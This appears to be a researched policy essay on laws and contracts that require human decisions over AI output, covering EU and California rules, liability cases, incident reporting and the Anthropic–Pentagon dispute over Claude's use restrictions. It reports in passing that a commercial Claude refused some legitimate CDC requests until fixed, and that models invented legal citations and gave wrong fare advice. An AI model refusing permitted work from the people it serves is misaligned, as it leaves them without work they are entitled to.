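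Supervision can end for some drugs before others. August AI's pilot will start with the lower-risk drugs on its list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. A state could let an AI renew allergy tablets alone after physicians had reviewed a few hundred renewals without finding a problem, but require a physician to approve renewals of the blood thinner apixaban until many thousands had passed review. Patients would get most of the convenience early, because low-risk renewals are common, and doctors could spend their time on the renewals where a mistake could kill someone.

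## Where law and contracts require a human decision

Some laws and contracts would still require a person to be involved in the decision even if a language model had passed every test of its error rate. People defend these rules for reasons that would still apply if the model were more accurate.

One reason to require a human decision is that somebody must answer for the outcome. An official who wrongly stops a family's benefits can explain the decision and lose their job over it, and a model can do neither. The best counterargument is that a company can answer for its machines without having a person check each decision, as Waymo does for its cars. Green warned that adding a reviewer can weaken accountability. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But a company that pays compensation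 may still be unable to explain why its model decided as it did.

Another reason to require a human decision is that people must be able to contest a decision that harms them. Letting them appeal to a person afterwards would provide this, and would take far less work than reviewing every decision in advance. But an appeal can't help someone who has already died, and few people appeal. KFF, a health research group, found that people insured through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of their denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed about 44% of the denials that were appealed.

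The last reason is that some decisions may be wrong to delegate at all. In a 2013 report to the UN, the legal scholar Christof Heyns asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if the machines saved lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers. If he is right, requiring a human decision would lead to the deaths of civilians whom a machine would have spared. Holding a company responsible and providing a working appeal would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a person facing death is owed.

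### What the rules demand of a reviewer

| Rule | When a person is required | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | Change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | While a high-risk system is in use | Ignore, override or reverse its output, or stop it |
| SB 947 (California) | Firing or discipline that relies primarily on software | Corroborate the output with evidence, or reject it |
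| SB 1120 (California) | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical need | Decide, as a licensed clinician |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

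Adding a nominal human reviewer does not exempt a company from the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. EU regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in some of Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Later that year, the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though a bank formally decides on the loan.

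Britain has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision still counts as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. It generally doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so a person who watches and can step in may be enough. The rules are stricter for identifying people by their faces or other biometric data, where two people usually have to confirm the result. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, though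 awareness is a weak remedy, since trained physicians still followed a chatbot's planted errors. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that from July 2027 employers may not rely solely on software to fire or discipline someone. If they rely primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags a worker as often absent. If the file shows that the worker was on protected leave, the employer can't use the finding.

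A manager who merely clicks "approve" would break California's law. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one factor among several. The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring and promotion too, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom had objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools.

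California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also limited denials by AI. Software can generally still approve care on its own. This makes sense for patients, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. With prescription renewals, however, a wrong approval can hurt someone. California was stricter than Utah here too. A second new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

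Requiring a doctor to make a decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor thinks about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The software it used was far simpler than a language model. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so such a review would break SB 1120, but a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's records to discover the violation.

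### Who pays for an error

Police in San Bruno could not ticket a driverless taxi that made an illegal U-turn. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. Someone injured by a Waymo car also has an obvious company to sue, because Waymo develops the driving software and runs the service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once fully in force, will make an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves and protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it.

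Lawyers are responsible for invented citations in their filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries, so a chatbot's low error rate would not excuse a failure to check. California has also banned lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

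In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for a chatbot's answer that no person had reviewed. The chatbot, on Air Canada's website, told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page of the site said that he couldn't. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the company was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

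So a court can hold someone responsible for an output that nobody checked. But neither the lawyers nor the airline had built the model, and they could do little about its errors except check its work or stop using it. Liability also makes a company pay for its errors only if people bring claims, and few customers would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

The EU's new product liability rules will affect developers more directly. They cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and can make its producer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of negligence. They apply to injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, so they would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money.

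### Reporting AI incidents

The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, requires a report on specified kinds of crashes, whoever was at fault. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 criminal fine, for hiding details in its reports on a pedestrian its car had dragged.

Duties to report AI incidents are newer than duties to report self-driving car crashes, and they depend more on judgement. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, usually within 15 days. A company first has to recognise that its system probably contributed, which is harder with bad medical advice than with a crash.

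Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition focuses on catastrophic risks and on deaths or injuries, so it would not cover the deletion of PocketOS's database. The law is closer to a rule requiring reports of only the worst car crashes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a US Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

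Like NHTSA's crash rule, these AI rules don't require companies to report how much work their systems did, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the reports.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to require a human decision by contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense and lost its contracts with the department.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions on the use of Claude. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude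 "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, noting that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger while also treating its product as essential.

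Anthropic justified its two restrictions differently. Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought weapons that select and attack targets without a person might also prove critical. But he wrote that today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on improving the systems. He opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly because he thought it incompatible with democracy. A more capable model would weaken his case against the weapons, but it would strengthen his case against surveillance because it could assemble scattered records into a fuller picture of someone's life.

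His statement did not include an error rate for Claude at choosing targets, an acceptable rate, or a comparison with soldiers. The claim is still plausible, given how inconsistently agents perform on much simpler tasks. It is also somewhat more credible because Anthropic turned down business by making it, although a reputation for caution has commercial value too.

The Pentagon's strongest argument was also about reliability. Commanders have to know that software will work during an operation, and they can be less certain of that if the supplier builds limits into its model or might object to how the military uses it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned that undisclosed guardrails in the product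 could endanger soldiers and civilians.

Officials also argued that the law and elected leaders, rather than a company, should set the limits on military force. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that they denied wanting to take people out of targeting decisions. If that denial was accurate, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have had little effect on the military at the time. But the Pentagon could change its position later, and the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous".

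The Pentagon could simply have changed supplier, and Amodei offered to help it do so. Instead, on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

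### Two rulings and an unfinished case

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied it a chance to respond first. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

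On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that, under the relevant law, the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

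The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the two laws differ. The judges also emphasised different facts. Lin noted that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be true, because Anthropic can train a model to refuse requests that a contract alone wouldn't make it refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

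At the May hearing, two judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the Pentagon's caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets, or whether a person must choose them.

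Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

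Anthropic's restriction could keep a person in the decision only where the military used Claude. Nolan reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts allowing all lawful uses, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he would seek the same two limits. If it matters that a human makes the decision to kill, a rule binding the military and all its suppliers would protect that far better than one company's terms of service.

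### Would a perfect model settle it?

Cummings, whose five lessons from self-driving cars appeared in 2023, wants to ban generative AI that controls, directs or guides any weapon. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings's position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, proposes keeping the ban until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test facilities. The ban would go further than Anthropic's restriction because it would also cover a model that guides a weapon under a person's supervision.

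She separates four levels of reasoning. Skills keep a drone balanced in the air, and rules keep it inside a set area. Knowledge is needed when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when most of the facts are uncertain. She argues that conventional software handles the first two well, while no drone can yet do the others. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and signal delay kept its remote operators from stepping in. She thinks adding a language model would not supply the missing judgement, and its hallucinations would add uncertainty.

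Much of her evidence is dated because it concerns GPT-4, including a 12% success rate at planning and a 28.6% rate of hallucinations in scientific writing. Those rates also come from text tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a newer model would pick the wrong target. Her example of a decision that needs expertise is the 1991 American bombing of an Iraqi factory with a sign identifying it as a baby milk plant. Humans made that decision, and people still dispute whether the factory was a legitimate target.

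That example also shows how hard it would be to answer her argument, or Amodei's, with evidence. Both arguments would in principle allow AI to control weapons once it was reliable enough. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of no more than one wrongful strike in 1,000 would take 3,000 strikes without one, and somebody would have to confirm whom each strike had hit. That is often impossible in war, and enemies change tactics to defeat whatever worked last time. Simulations would help only to the extent that they resembled the next war.

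Heyns's objection would apply even if the machines had a perfect record. Anyone who accepts it still has to specify which decision a person must make. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that someone approves each target. Even if a rule did require approval, an officer could accept a machine's targets as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly rejected claims.

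Better software would weaken only part of the case for civilian rules such as SB 947. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, defended it partly by pointing out that AI systems are prone to errors and bias. He also argued that people must stay in control of AI, which would still apply if the systems became more accurate. A worker fired on an accurate system's decision may still want to tell someone what the data left out.
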